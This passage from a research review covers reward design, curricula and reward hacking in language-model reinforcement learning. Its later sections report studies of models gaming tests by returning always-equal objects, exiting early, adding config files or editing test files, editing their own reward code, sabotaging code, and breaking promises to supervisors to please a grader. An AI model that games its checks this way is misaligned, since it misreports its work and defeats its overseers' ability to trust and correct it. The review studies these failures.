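In mathematics, the switch has worked better. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 tries. For the first 230 updates, a copy of the same model scored each response's progress from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a worked solution, which the model in training never saw. The full reward then replaced this score for another 500 updates. The table compares the result with a model that received the full reward in both phases.

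| Test set | Original model | Full reward in both phases | Judge's score, then full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.5% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| AIME 2026 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 40.6% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 31.4% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The comparison is not quite even, because the judge used the worked solutions and extra computation. But access to the solutions alone doesn't explain the gain. When Xiang and colleagues trained a model to imitate the same solutions before the second phase, it ended up less accurate than the original model on all four test sets. The judge did need the solutions to tell right responses from wrong ones. Its average error rate was 18% with the correct solution, 39% with no solution and 50% with the solution to another problem.

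Programming was an exception here too. A separate experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model and only the first phase. The judge's score raised accuracy on a set of programming problems from 36.5% to 41.9%, while the full reward raised it to 55.0%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that running the code already provides a strong signal, and that a correct program can look quite different from the reference solution.

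### What a perfect partial score implies

A comparison of the first phases shows that the amount of exposure to the partial reward does not explain why the sorting warm-up did so much damage.

| Partial reward | Responses in the first phase | What a perfect score implies | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 61,440 | nothing about the schedule | no improvement |
| Tests passed, HAS | about 76,800 | a solved puzzle, if the tests are thorough | nearly 100% |
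| Tests passed, ordinary programs | 262,144 | a solved problem, if the tests are thorough | same as the full reward alone |
| Judge's score, mathematics | 82,800 | a complete solution, if the judge is right | about 3 to 6 points above the full reward alone |

When a perfect partial score implies a solved task, a complete solution always has the highest reward in its group, so its advantage is never negative, though other responses can still crowd it out by gaining probability faster. The sorting reward penalised correct schedules for leaving out overlapping activities whenever the rest of the group was well sorted. The warm-up therefore trained the model to avoid the responses that the next phase would reward.

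This property does not guarantee success, since the reward for PREPEND had it too. Rewards can also have it to different degrees. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to write programs under increasingly strict rewards. The loosest reward used only the tests with the shortest inputs, so a correct but slow program could earn a perfect score. Looser rewards led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, and stricter ones led to more wrong answers, but the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly the same. A program still needs a working method to pass the short tests, so even the loosest reward covered much more of its task than sorting does.

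The explanation fits the results, but no published experiment seems to have varied this property alone, and the runs differ in other ways. The model had no ability on HAS to lose, whereas the scheduling model may have lost some ability at its task. Xiang and colleagues used a KL penalty in their first phase, while Alam and Rastogi used none. The time allowed for recovery also differed. The longest sorting warm-up probably left only 90 updates for recovery, in which the model produced about half as many responses as the HAS model did during its 450 flat updates. The scheduling model's training may have ended during a similar flat stretch.

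Two experiments would help distinguish between these explanations. In the scheduling task, the warm-up could reward each correct decision to take or skip an activity. The sorted list in the sample problem would then earn three fifths, and only the correct schedule would earn 1. In HAS, the warm-up could use only tests in which the robot should be accepted, so a factory that accepts everything would earn a perfect score. If the scheduling model then recovered after 30 updates and the HAS model no longer did, the explanation would be much stronger.

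### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can also add partial credit to the full reward instead of replacing it. The potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell can do this safely in any task. With a language model, the potential Φ gives a value to each state, which is the prompt plus the text written so far. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

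The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less unless it equals 1. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that, for tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state.

Suppose that γ is 1 and that the potential starts at 0, rises to 0.5 once the model has written a correct sort in its reasoning, and returns to 0 at the end of the response.

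| Response | Bonus for the sort | Bonus at the end | Full reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts, then gives the correct schedule | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorts, then submits the sorted list | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the correct schedule without sorting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bonuses cancel, so the totals rank the responses as the full reward does. Without the deduction at the end, the sorted list would earn 0.5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus the model can collect only once may change which behaviour earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, adding a reward of any other form may make a worse policy earn the most. Later researchers extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes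 ways to convert other bonuses, such as rewards for exploring, into a form that doesn't change which policy is best.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not whether training finds it. *HarnessMDP* (2026) adds up the bonuses over a whole task and shows that they change the expected total reward only by the potential of the starting state. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so each total shifts by the same amount, and GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's average. If every response fails, every advantage is still zero. A safe bonus added to the total in this way therefore cannot mislead the model or end a zero-reward stall. It can speed up learning in methods that evaluate each step by its immediate reward plus a prediction of later reward.

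Gao and colleagues used similar cancelling terms to stop their model from padding its solutions. Their second correction rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and gives the last step no step reward. The sum then depends only on the first step's score, so extra steps add nothing. On the MATH problems, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the data with the uncorrected step scores, 30.6% with the correctness reward alone, and 31.4% with the step scores and both corrections. The corrections removed the damage, but in this comparison the corrected step scores improved on the correctness reward alone by less than a percentage point.

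### Adding, gating or switching

Besides adding partial credit and switching away from it, a designer can gate it by giving it only when the response meets some condition.

| Design | Reward | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | full reward + w × partial reward | partial credit outweighs complete solutions |
| Gating | partial reward if a condition holds, otherwise 0 | the model rarely meets the condition |
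| Switching | partial reward first, full reward later | the model loses abilities that the first reward leaves out |

Adding the partial reward to the full reward keeps the full reward in force throughout, which is why the mixed scheduling reward could work where sorting alone failed. The result depends heavily on the partial reward's weight, w. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each mathematics solution into six parts and sampled several continuations from each cut. They gave each part a bonus based on how much it changed the share of continuations that reached the right answer. With a weight of 1 or less, accuracy after the same number of updates was within three points of that with the full reward alone. With a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower, even though the bonus still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent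 estimate of what would improve accuracy. A bonus can therefore do harm when its weight is too high, as well as when it rewards the wrong thing.

Partial credit of this kind also requires the model to generate much more text. With four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of all the text generated. For the same amount of text, Singh and colleagues could make 584 updates with the full reward but only 50 with the added reward, and the model trained with the added reward finished 14.3 points behind. With equal training time, it was still 7.8 points behind. These models could already solve some of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like HAS, where more updates with the full reward would have achieved nothing. Counting the tests passed requires almost no extra computation, because the checker runs the tests anyway.

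*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gates its reward. The model changes an existing program and earns the share of requested checks that the new version passes, but only if everything that worked before still works. Passing three of 12 checks without breaking anything earns 0.25, while passing all 12 but breaking one existing function earns 0. The condition is easy to meet at the start of training because the unchanged program already meets it. A gate on the scheduling task would be harder to design. If the model earned sorting credit only when its schedule had no overlaps, it could sort the list in its reasoning and then submit a single activity, which has nothing to overlap with.

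Other designers keep partial credit but make it less generous. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, so passing only the first half earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. In the earlier example of 16 responses, squaring the shares would raise the complete solution's advantage from 1.69 to 2.02, still far below the 3.87 it receives under the full reward. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that simply counting tests biases training, and weights each test by its difficulty. But when Li and colleagues tried a difficulty-weighted reward, it did no better than the full reward.

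Sun and colleagues switched to the full reward at about the point where the partial reward had stopped improving, and even a tiny rate of complete solutions was enough for the model to keep learning. For a reward like sorting, waiting for the partial score to level off is the wrong rule, because the score can keep rising while correct schedules disappear. It would be safer to track complete solutions throughout the warm-up and switch as soon as their number starts to fall.

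## Do easier problems or a better order of problems help?

A trainer can also keep the reward and change the problems. Adding easier problems can get training started when the model would otherwise get no reward, provided that what it learns from them also works on the hard ones. The order of the problems usually matters less. In two controlled comparisons from 2026, a random mixture did as well as or better than a schedule from easy to hard. But hardly any of the experiments on problem difficulty or order began with a model that had settled on a shortcut, because nearly all of them used a model that could not yet do the task or could already do some of it.

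### Which easy graphs helped

The clearest case is Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph task. On the hard graphs, which had ten branches of ten nodes, their model never earned a reward. The researchers kept the reward and the training method the same and changed only which graphs they mixed with the hard ones, in equal proportions.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Result on new hard graphs |
|---|---|
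| None | none solved |
| Two branches of five nodes | no useful progress; training reward stuck near 0.5 |
| Five branches of two nodes | no useful progress; training reward stuck near 0.5 |
| Five branches of five nodes | about 85% solved |
| All three kinds | solved; training reward reached 1.0 |

When branches had only two nodes, the model found the answer by looking it up in the prompt's list of edges and never learned to go back and try another branch. Searching only two branches can't fully explain the failure on the mixture that included two-branch graphs. A model that followed two branches accurately would have found the right one 20% of the time on ten-branch graphs and averaged about 0.6 on the mixture, and training could have reinforced those successes. The model probably also made mistakes in following the longer branches, or learned to rule out one branch and assume the other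 was correct.

On graphs with five branches, a model that habitually searches only two still finds the end point 40% of the time, but searching more branches finds it more often. Rollouts in the same group therefore earn different rewards, and the update reinforces the fuller search. Prakash and Buvanesh describe the result as learning skills, such as following a branch to its end without inventing nodes, or trying the branches one by one. A model with these skills only has to combine them, which is much more likely than producing the whole correct response by chance.

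Most of the improvement came from the easier graphs themselves. A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes already solved about 65% of the hard ones. The mixture in the last row of the table still contained the two-branch graphs, but they did no lasting harm once other graphs made the two-branch habit fail. Because it is hard to know in advance which problems are suitable, the researchers recommend including every available level of difficulty. They tested this with one small model on one task.

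### Why denser rewards did not help

The other methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried on the hard graphs failed for different reasons. Under ordinary Dr. GRPO, all five rollouts for a graph earned zero, so there was nothing to reinforce. VinePPO samples three completions from the point before each step and three from the point after it, then credits the step with the change in average reward. When every completion fails, that change is zero. Methods like this assign credit to the steps that led to a success, so they can't help until at least one completion succeeds.

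Rewarding Progress, the third method, takes the continuations from a second policy, called the prover, and adds the step credit to the ordinary reward. The first prover picked the best of four samples from the starting model, and this prover never solved the task either. The researchers then used the models trained on the five-branch graphs to build provers that could solve the task. With these provers, about 50% to 60% of the steps received some credit, but the model still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A strong prover can also recover from a bad step, so its success is weak evidence that the step was good.

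The fourth method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for at least one success in several tries, here eight, to encourage more varied responses. It pushes the model towards successful responses and away from failed ones. The model had no successes, so it was only pushed away from failures, and its responses grew longer and repeated the same characters. A strong KL penalty at the start kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the instability to weights that become very large when failure is nearly certain. In their formula, however, only the weight on successes becomes very large. The weight on failures stays between 7 and 8 at any failure rate, so a likelier cause is that there were no successes to balance the push away from failures.

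All four methods solved small graphs with three branches of three nodes, so bugs in the code are unlikely to explain the failures. The starting model already succeeded on these small graphs about 20% of the time. The reward for passing tests, which worked as a warm-up on the HAS programming puzzles, doesn't require the model to solve a whole problem first, because an incomplete program can pass some of the tests.

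### Equally hard problems can prepare a model differently

Sun and colleagues also tried a curriculum that trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. In REGEX, the factory must accept tapes that match a general pattern of colours. In COMPR, it must read the tape as a binary number, with blue as 1 and red as 0, and accept it if the number is large enough, for example at least 27. Four leading language models had done about equally well on the two families.

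The model that went through REGEX solved nearly all the HAS puzzles in the final stage, while the one that went through COMPR stayed at a low success rate. Sun and colleagues explain that REGEX and HAS both require a factory that detects patterns, whereas COMPR requires arithmetic. This is plausible, but COMPR may also have been harder than REGEX for this model, even if the two are equally hard for other models. A model that learned less in the COMPR stage would also have been less prepared for HAS.

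Experiments with simulated bouncing balls tested how well skills learned on easy problems transfer. A model was trained for 300 updates on the basic level of six families of problems, then tested on new problems.

| New problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic level | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Two practised skills combined | 60–70% |
| Problems that need a new idea, such as perfectly periodic motion | almost none |

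*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives a condition that fits these results. It measures a task's difficulty by how rarely the model reasons correctly on it. A curriculum then saves samples if and only if the combined difficulty of its stages is no greater, up to constant factors, than the difficulty of learning the target directly. If correct HAS programs were as rare after the COMPR stage as before it, the final stage would need as many samples as learning HAS directly, and the earlier stages would only add to that number.

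### Revealing part of the solution

When no suitable easier problems exist, a trainer can make the hard problem easier by supplying the beginning of a solution. Suppose a solution has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. The model completes the whole solution with probability pⁿ, but if it is given all the steps except the last, it succeeds with probability p. Once it has learned the last step, the trainer can hide the last two, and so on.

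*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, a method that adjusts how much of the solution the model sees separately for each problem. Suppose the model has seen 60% of a solution. If the average reward of its rollouts is below a threshold, the model sees a random share of at least 60% on the next attempt. Otherwise, it sees between 0% and 60%.

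They designed a task on which the usual methods should fail. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely. The second must be the parity (1 if the number of ones is odd, otherwise 0) of the free bit, the matching input bit and the previous parity. Guessing gets one pair right half the time, but all 16 only once in 65,536 attempts. A correct response earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one in the right format earns 0.1.

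Supervised fine-tuning on 1,024 examples taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model only the format. Ordinary reinforcement learning from that point stayed at a reward of 0.1, whereas AdaBack solved the task in fewer than 700 updates. Like AdaBack, the earlier method R3 reveals partial solutions, but it mixes all the lengths from the start and took more than 16,000 updates to reach a reward of 0.8. Order therefore mattered a great deal, perhaps because only a small share of R3's partial solutions were the right length for the model to learn its next step.

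The gains on mathematics problems were smaller. Amani and colleagues compared AdaBack with ordinary reinforcement learning on five sets of problems and two model sizes. When both methods started from supervised models that had seen the same worked solutions, AdaBack did better in eight of the ten comparisons, by 2 to 10 points, and worse in the other two, by 2 points or less. Its advantage over R3 was much smaller than on the parity task. R3 was slightly ahead on grade-school problems, and AdaBack was ahead by 1.0 and 2.4 points on the hardest set. AdaBack did not help when a model could solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred updates.

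### Keeping problems at a suitable difficulty

A trainer can also choose problems according to how well the model is doing. Rewards of 0 or 1 vary most when the model succeeds half the time. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, try to keep training near this point with a method called AdaRFT. They first give each problem a difficulty score from 0 to 100, the percentage of 128 attempts on which a separate model fails. Each update uses the 1,024 problems closest to a target difficulty, which then changes as follows:

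new target = old target + 50 × tanh(2 × (average reward − 0.5))

The tanh function limits large changes, and the target always stays within the range of the scores. The target rises by about 27 points if the model averages 0.8 and falls by the same amount if it averages 0.2.

The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems after 100 updates. The filtered version of PPO left out problems that the model solved at most 10% or at least 90% of the time.

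| Training problems | AdaRFT | Ordinary PPO | Filtered PPO | Fixed schedule, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly hard | 46.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 45.5% |
| Evenly spread | 46.9% | 44.7% | 44.6% | 44.3% |
| Mostly easy | 45.9% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 43.5% |

The adaptive method, AdaRFT, did best each time, though each figure comes from a single run. It was also faster, as ordinary PPO needed 13 to 24 more updates to match the accuracy it reached after 40. The fixed schedule beat ordinary PPO only when most problems were hard, which suggests that responding to the model's progress matters more than moving from easy to hard at a set pace.

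These comparisons leave out the computation needed to score the problems' difficulty. Scoring 10,000 problems with 128 attempts each requires 1.28 million responses, while 100 training updates use only 102,400 prompts. Trainers can reuse the scores, and Shi and colleagues found that about 64 attempts per problem give nearly the same scores. Difficulty ratings by GPT-4o require much less computation. Training with them also improved on ordinary PPO, but by less than training with the measured scores.

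Training mostly on problems that a model solves about half the time could make it forget the ones it has already mastered. Li reports such a case in *Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a student project at Stanford. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Li used RLOO to train a model with half a billion parameters in three ways. Sampling all the problems at random gave a pass@1 of 53.0%. Using only three-number problems for the first half of training, then all of them, gave 56.2%. A sampler that favoured problems with a success rate near 50% gave only 39.3%, and accuracy on the easier three-number problems fell from 74.2% to 54.9%.

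Li concludes that keeping solved problems in the mix matters more than the order of the problems. There is reason to doubt this, even apart from the single run and the 50 test problems. The sampler gave new problems a weight of 4, half-solved ones 0.30 and solved ones 0.05. The public collection holds about 490,000 problems, and a run of 100 updates with 128 prompts each can reach at most 12,800 of them. If Li drew on the whole collection, nearly every prompt would have been new, as with random sampling, and the drop would need another explanation.

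In another student project on Countdown, the same curriculum helped GRPO but left RLOO performing worse than the supervised model it started from. The reward gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and an example response kept repeating its answer instead of stopping. The students interpreted this as gaming the format credit, because training reward was higher with the curriculum than without it, but the curriculum's easier problems would have raised the reward anyway. A third project trained on three-number problems first, as Li did, but with much smaller batches, and its reward fell to zero. Because these results are so inconsistent, they are best treated as illustrations.

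### Ordered and mixed training compared

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, isolated the effect of problem order. They trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on arithmetic word problems and on puzzles about who is lying. The difficulty of these problems depends on their structure, such as the number of inference steps. They compared random sampling with two easy-to-hard schedules and two hard-to-easy schedules, all using the same number of updates. No schedule consistently beat random sampling with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning.

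One of the smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B, trained on word problems with one to five steps. On problems with 11 or more steps, its accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with the easy-to-hard order. On another type of problem, which required combining up to ten quantities, its accuracy on the hardest training level rose from 4% to 94% with either schedule.

This doesn't contradict the star-graph result, because Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether including easy problems matters, while Mordig and colleagues tested whether their order does. Random sampling included the easy problems throughout, so both schedules gave the model something it could solve. Mordig and colleagues also used only fixed schedules and did not measure how fast the models learned, so adaptive methods such as AdaRFT may still save time.

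Strict ordering can even hurt performance. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model (107 million parameters) on questions about invented stories in which people exchange objects. They varied the number of events the model had to trace and the amount of distracting detail. With 220,000 training tasks per schedule, mixing all the levels worked better than moving from easy to hard in three stages, and three stages worked better than six.

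Zhu and colleagues suggest that each change of stage overwrites earlier skills and uses up training while the model adapts. The staged schedules improved results on harder problems but worsened them on the rest. The researchers ran each schedule once and caution against drawing strong conclusions from differences of a few points. They also argue that several studies that found gains from ordering did not hold the total amount of training fixed. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) likewise found that no fixed schedule was consistently best across reasoning tasks. Its alternative adjusts the mixture of difficulty levels during training according to how much practice at one level seems to help at another.

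A trainer can also introduce the grading criteria one at a time, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) does for short stories. When a judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped improving consistently. In the paper's method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs, at first on one criterion. Every 100 updates, the trainer adds a new criterion, which gets half the total weight, and the earlier criteria share the other half.

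Stories from this method were still improving after 1,000 updates and beat the starting model's about 75% of the time, compared with 55% to 65% for the fixed list. The fixed list used absolute scores, while this method used pairwise comparison, which may explain part of the gain because it can still rank the stories in a group when all of them are poor. Because the new criteria were part of the training from early on, the experiment shows only that they can delay gaming, not that they can reverse it.

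### When the model already has a shortcut

The star-graph mixtures were also used from the start of training, so they show that suitable problems prevent the habit of searching only two branches, but not that such problems remove it. A direct test would be to add the five-branch graphs to the training of the model that was stuck near 0.5. That model would probably recover if it still sometimes searched a third branch, because those responses would get more reward.

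After ordinary training on the parity task, the model had also collected all the partial credit, a reward of 0.1, without solving anything. It was still much easier to help than the scheduling model was after its long sorting warm-up. Because all the parity model's rollouts earned the same 0.1, training had hardly changed it, and it still got each step right about half the time. But the sorting reward had trained the scheduling model not to leave activities out.

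Shorter problems would not be enough for the scheduling model, because the sorted list is the correct answer whenever no activities overlap. A method like AdaRFT could make the problem worse. When reward fell to zero, the method would switch to the easiest problems, which probably include many without overlaps. The shortcut would earn reward there, so the target difficulty would rise and the reward would fall again, but the model would not have learned to schedule.

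Problems with exactly one activity to leave out would be more useful, because the shortcut fails on them and a correct answer departs from it only once. In the earlier illustrative calculation, 30 updates on the sorting reward lowered the chance of leaving out a given activity to 0.025%. If all 2,048 rollouts in each batch were on problems of this kind, about one correct schedule would appear every two updates, or about 46 in the remaining 90 updates.

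Partial solutions could supply rewards even sooner. If the prompt gave the whole correct list of IDs, the model would only have to count them to earn the answer reward. The trainer could then hide the last ID, then the last two. The hard part would be continuing the list, because after 5 and 2 in the sample problem, the model would habitually add both 3 and 4 instead of only 4. No published experiment seems to have tested either approach on a model that had already settled on a shortcut.

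## Does correcting the reward undo gaming that a model has already learned?

Correcting the reward can stop a model from gaming the tasks that the correction covers, as long as the model still finds honest solutions to them. In the most direct test, gaming on programming problems fell from 40% of responses to 3%, and honest solutions recovered. But the gaming returned within 22 updates when the researchers restored the flawed reward, and in other experiments some of it persisted on tasks the correction did not cover. The scheduling model did not return to correct schedules after the switch, even though its shortcut no longer earned reward.

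### Corrections that covered only some tasks

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model at the AI company Anthropic on a series of tasks whose flawed rewards allowed increasingly serious gaming. In the first task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could earn reward by marking unfinished work as complete on a checklist. The final task, which they used only for testing, let the model edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model that had not trained on the series never did so in 100,000 trials.

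Retraining the model on the early tasks, this time rewarding honest responses, made gaming on those tasks negligible. The model also edited its reward less often, even though the retraining did not cover that task, but it did not stop entirely. It had edited its reward in only about 0.14% of trials before the retraining, so this is weak evidence about gaming that has come to dominate a model's responses.

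MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied more frequent gaming in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to fool programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to fool the tests and also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks that required tools. Yudelson and Ivanov note in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026) that more varied safety training did work. The safety training rewarded good behaviour on other tasks rather than correcting the coding reward, but here too the training worked best on tasks like the ones it used.

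Gaming does not always lead to such wide misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. Many of them learned to game the tests, but their behaviour elsewhere varied widely. In one test, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds framed a colleague at rates of 65% and 39%. One run of a larger model learned to game the tests and then stopped without any correction. A fall in gaming after a correction is therefore stronger evidence that the correction worked if a copy of the model that keeps the flawed reward continues to game.

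### Switching to the true reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) made this comparison in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They used GRPO to train the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on competition problems. The flawed reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete set. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run. They counted a response as gaming if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete set and less than 0.1 on a complete one.

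The model improved at first, and its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around update 100. Gaming then displaced honest solutions, and the pass rate fell to 12% by the end of the run. At about update 180, when 40% of responses gamed the tests, the researchers made copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward.

| Reward after update 180 | Gaming afterwards |
|---|---|
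| Same flawed tests | rose towards 65% |
| Flawed tests, only the equality trick still possible | 61% of responses used it after 60 updates |
| Flawed tests, only the configuration file still possible | 54% used it |
| Flawed tests, only the early exit still possible | 49% used it |
| Complete tests | 6% within 20 updates, later 3% |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% |

Gaming also fell under random rewards, so a fall in gaming alone does not show that the model has relearned the task. Under the complete tests, honest solutions recovered towards 49%, about their earlier peak, which is better evidence of relearning.

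Closing two of the three loopholes did not help, because the model moved to the third and gamed more than it had before they were closed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar result for a learned reward model. Responses that had exploited one reward model were used to train a second. In training with the second, the reward kept rising while scores on a separate test rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which simulates how societies close loopholes in their rules, also finds that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward function itself.

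Removing some of the examples that taught a model to game may have no effect either. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of gaming. The fine-tuned model scored 63.5 on a 100-point scale of gaming, compared with 20.9 for the original. Leaving out 151 of the demonstrations, or a quarter, did not change the score.

### Why the gaming came back so quickly

Beigi and colleagues also took a copy that had trained on the complete tests for 80 updates and switched it back to the flawed tests. Gaming rose from 3% to 25% in 22 updates, while reaching 25% the first time had taken 164.

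They believe that the complete tests suppressed the tricks but left the model's knowledge of them intact. To measure this knowledge, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that fooled the flawed tests. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it exploited them. When training switched to the complete tests, the model showed a strong grasp of all three points for about 74% of the programs. After training on the complete tests, the figure was still 71%.

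However, a programmer who never cheats could also answer these questions, so answering them doesn't show that a model is inclined to write programs that fool tests. Gaming may also have returned quickly simply because it was more common at the start the second time. In the two-strategy model used earlier for the sorting switch, a strategy takes about 7.4 times as long to reach 25% from 0.4% as it does from 3%. If the original model fooled the tests in 0.4% of its responses, the 3% that remained after the correction could account for the whole difference between 164 updates and 22. To separate the explanations, researchers could keep training on the complete tests until gaming is as rare as it was originally, and then restore the flawed tests.

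### Does the correction carry over to other tasks?

Beigi and colleagues' results after the switch cover only programming problems like those used in training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) also measured gaming outside the training task. Their model worked on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the student projects. It wrote its answer in one file and could also edit the file that tested the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning with the editable test then raised the rate of gaming from nearly zero to 96%.

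In separate runs, the researchers deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever a response passed the test by cheating. Each penalty kept gaming below 20%, and correct answers continued to improve. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating after training without a penalty. Penalties lowered this to as little as 15%, compared with 3% for the model before this training. On a second set of problems, from LeetCode, the rate fell from 14% to 3%.

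So the penalty also reduced gaming on problems that it never covered, even though the gaming there took a different form, with the model copying expected answers into its programs instead of editing the test. But the penalised runs started from the model that had seen a few cheating examples, not from the one that cheated 96% of the time. They are therefore weaker evidence that a penalty can reverse gaming than that it can prevent most of it.

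The GRPO formula suggests when such a penalty would fail. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, four that cheat and two that fail the test. If cheating loses 0.25 of a full reward of 1, it still earns more than the average and gets an advantage of +0.33. If it loses 0.75, its advantage is −0.33. But if the group contains no correct answers, cheating has a positive advantage even with the larger deduction, because it earns 0.25 and the failures earn nothing, so a penalty of this size could not recover a model that had stopped finding correct answers.

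### Why a general disposition could outlast a repair

Beyond learning particular tricks, a model might learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its responses) rewards, and then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the developer's leadership prefers single ones, while in the other set these preferences are reversed. The more often the two copies differ in the direction the grader supposedly rewards, the more the model favors the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

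They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. On two of the four main tests, the shift toward the grader was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

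Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
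|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the late version, learning that the grader rewards honesty had much the same effect as a successful correction. But the honesty depended on that belief, so it might not last if the belief changed.

Training that rewards gaming can also strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preference. In a comparison using one of the coding styles, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to game its rewards shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, while the original shifted 33. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

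Højmark and colleagues did not retrain these models on a corrected reward, but they explain why doing so might fail. Once the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that aims to satisfy users and one that aims to satisfy the grader give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first. If the flawed reward had already made reward-seeking the more common strategy, training on the corrected reward could make it more common still, as can happen with any two strategies that earn the same reward.

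Adding tasks where the previous grader rewards something other than what users want would not help if the model correctly predicts what the new grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, warns that training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes about rewards.

Rewarding the final answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, training reinforced only programs that did not single out particular test cases, yet the model became more likely to write programs that did. A discussion of the result attributes this to reinforced responses in which the model considered singling out test cases but decided against it.

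Yudelson and Ivanov offer some evidence against a general disposition to game rewards. They also trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on various programming tasks with exploitable rewards. The models gamed some unfamiliar tasks more often than before this training, but on others they tried one trick and gave up. In a maze task, the models could have found the reward function by searching the files. They seldom looked, but they exploited it when they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks, with only a slight drive to use them.

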